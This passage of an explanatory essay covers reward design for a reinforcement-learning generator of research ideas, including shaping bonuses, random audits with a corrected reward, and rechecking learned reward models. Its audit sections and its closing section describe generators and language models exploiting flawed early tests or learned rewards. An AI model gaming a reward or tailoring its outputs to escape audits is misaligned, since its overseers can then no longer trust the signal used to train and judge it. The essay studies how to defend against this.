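total bonus = γⁿΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the last potential is zero, the total depends only on the starting point. Every course of action from that point gets the same adjustment, so the best one under the original reward is still the best.

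The potential is zero before any experiment, then equals the current forecast of the final outcome, and returns to zero at the end. With γ at 1, the rewards for two example research ideas are as follows.

| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a small run | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Forecast after a larger run | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Final outcome | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reward after the small run | +0.8 | +0.3 |
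| Reward after the larger run | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Reward at the end | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total reward | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Idea A gets more credit at first, but each idea's total equals its final outcome. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several common algorithms, these bonuses have the same effect on learning as using the potentials as initial guesses. The early signal speeds up learning if the guesses are good, and later outcomes correct bad guesses.

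A builder can also improve the forecasts during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the guarantee still holds if the amount deducted on leaving a situation equals the amount credited on reaching it. If the old forecast credited an idea with 0.8, the builder must deduct 0.8, even if the new forecast would have credited it with only 0.6.

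The guarantee fails when ideas go no further than the early test. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the potentials remain in place at the end, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the learner should choose the ending with a true reward of 0. In the same way, if a builder drops idea A after the small run but leaves its 0.8 in place, that idea's reward is just the early signal.

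The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a sequence ends. But the builder would then have to take back the 0.8 as soon as idea A stopped. Every idea that stopped early would get a total of zero, whether its early result was excellent or terrible. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies the same problem in tasks where only reaching a goal earns a reward, and gives up the guarantee to learn faster.

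Shaping therefore suits an agent that carries each project through several stages to a real result, but it helps little with a generator that proposes thousands of ideas, almost all of which end after a short experiment.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the learner will find the best behaviour any sooner. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the size of the original rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most reports of faster learning come from simple problems, and that successful robotics projects have mostly used direct bonuses, which lack the theorem's guarantee about which behaviour is best.

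### Carry a random share of ideas to the final outcome

Drug companies often delayed their confirmatory trials, and laboratories tend to follow up only the ideas that look good. The designer of an intermediate research reward can avoid both problems by deciding in advance to measure the final outcome for a fixed share of ideas, chosen at random.

These audits can also correct the reward. Let f be the outcome that the early signal forecasts for an idea, Y the actual outcome and p the probability of an audit. A is 1 if the builder audits the idea and 0 otherwise. The corrected reward is

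reward = f + (A ÷ p) × (Y − f)

An idea's reward is its forecast, f, unless the idea is audited. If it is, the builder divides the forecast's error, Y − f, by p and adds the result to the forecast, so that each audited idea also accounts for similar ideas that nobody checked. Since A is 1 with probability p, the average reward is f + (Y − f), which is Y.

Suppose an idea exploits a flaw in the early test. Its forecast is 0.8, its true outcome is 0.2 and the builder audits 10% of ideas. Nine times out of ten, its reward is 0.8. Otherwise it is

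0.8 + 10 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −5.2

and the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−5.2) = 0.2. The exploit no longer pays on average, even though it usually escapes detection.

The audits must include ideas with low forecasts. An idea with a forecast of 0.2 and a true outcome of 0.9 gets a reward of 7.2 when the builder audits it, and 0.9 on average. If the builder audited only ideas with high forecasts, this one would always get 0.2, and the generator would learn to avoid such ideas. The builder should also decide at random whether to audit an idea only after the generator has submitted it, so that the generator can't tailor the idea to that choice.

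Zrnic and Candès (2024) use this formula in *Active Statistical Inference* to estimate averages when they can check only some cases. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines it in reinforcement learning, where a quick check such as a software test scores every attempt and a stricter one checks a few. The paper confirms that random audits with this correction give, on average, the same reward as auditing every attempt.

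That property is easy to lose because builders often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable. With a lower limit of −1, the −5.2 would become −1, and the exploit's average reward would rise from 0.2 to 0.62. Many algorithms also divide rewards by their spread within a group, so one very negative reward shrinks the influence of all the others. The result in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* about the average direction of training applies only when the algorithm skips this division.

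The correction also doesn't work for evolutionary search, which keeps the highest scorers. Nine out of ten exploits would go unaudited and keep their inflated scores. An ordinary idea with a forecast of 0.5 and an outcome of 0.6 would score 1.5 if the builder happened to audit it. In a search, it makes more sense to audit the leading ideas before building on them, and to use a separate random sample to check the forecasts.

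### The price of an audit

The corrected reward is right on average but very noisy for any one idea. Its standard deviation is

|Y − f| × √((1 − p) ÷ p)

The noise for the exploit with a forecast of 0.8 and an outcome of 0.2 depends on the share of ideas the builder audits.

| Share audited | Reward when audited | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −59.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 5% | −11.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
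| 10% | −5.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | −1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose a builder wants to detect a difference of 0.1 in average outcome between two kinds of idea. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the formula used earlier for blood-pressure trials shows that the builder would need about 5,100 ideas of each kind. If the forecasts were typically wrong by 0.1 instead of 0.6, the standard deviation would be 0.3 and about 140 of each kind would be enough. Random audits remove the bias from a poor early signal, but learning at a reasonable speed still requires a good one.

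The builder can also reduce the noise by auditing ideas more often when their forecasts are less certain, and dividing each correction by that idea's audit probability. Zrnic and Candès found that this targeting needed over 80% fewer checks than standard methods in some experiments. But *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that the noise can become very large if a forecast is badly wrong where it seemed reliable, as is likely with an exploit. If the forecast is off by 1 and the audit probability is 2%, the standard deviation is 7, compared with 3 if every idea has a 10% audit probability. A builder using targeted audits should therefore set a minimum probability for every idea.

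Another option is to estimate the typical error for each kind of idea. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes the corrected formula as a possibly biased prediction plus an estimate of its bias, and proposes sharing information about that bias between related tasks. A builder could similarly pool the audits of all changes to the learning rate. Pooling would make the correction less noisy, but wrong for an idea that differed from its group.

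*Audit Where Hacks Pay* also proposes a method that gives up an exact match with a full audit. The builder audits attempts at the same task together, starting with the tasks where the fewest attempts passed the initial check, and gives a fixed penalty to any attempt that passed without solving the task. These tasks come first because the algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so a rare pass would otherwise earn especially large credit. The builder audits a fixed share of the passes, so the number of audits falls as cheating becomes less common.

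All of this is much easier when an audit takes minutes. If a final test costs 100 times as much as an early experiment, auditing 10% of ideas costs ten times as much as all the early experiments together. Auditing 1% costs the same as the early experiments, but it increases the noise, as the table shows.

Delay is harder to deal with. A run as short as Si and colleagues' would end before anyone knew whether other groups could repeat and use an idea, so that outcome could not correct the reward during training. A builder could instead pause training for the days or weeks it might take to audit with a longer run on a larger model, then correct the reward to match the result. That result is itself a surrogate. Outcomes that arrive a year later can still show whether the larger run was a good substitute, in time for the next generator.

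### Recheck the signal as the generator changes

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that models exploit a learned reward more as their output moves away from the examples used to build it. A reward that passed its checks before training may therefore become unreliable soon after training begins.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to imitate an expert's scores, used it as the reward for a language model, and repeatedly updated it with new expert judgements. When the reward model learned only from the scores, each update made it agree with the expert again, but the language model was exploiting it again within 200 more training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments held up better. Lin and colleagues' fixed predictor was worse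 than chance by step 128.

These figures come from particular models and tasks, so the timing may differ elsewhere, but they suggest checking the signal after a certain amount of training, and always on the generator's latest ideas. The same study of expert feedback checked whether the learned reward and the expert agreed about which answers to the same question were better than average. Mixing questions can be misleading, since both might give high scores to all answers to an easy question. A builder should likewise compare ideas for the same research problem.

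Builders can use the new audits to retrain the forecaster as well as to correct individual rewards, but the retrained forecaster may overgeneralize from them. Lin and colleagues' predictor, for example, wrongly extended one correct result to other tasks. The corrected formula avoids this error because each audit changes only the reward of the tested idea. Retraining applies the audits' information to more ideas and with less noise, so it is worth doing if the builder holds out some audits to test the new forecaster.
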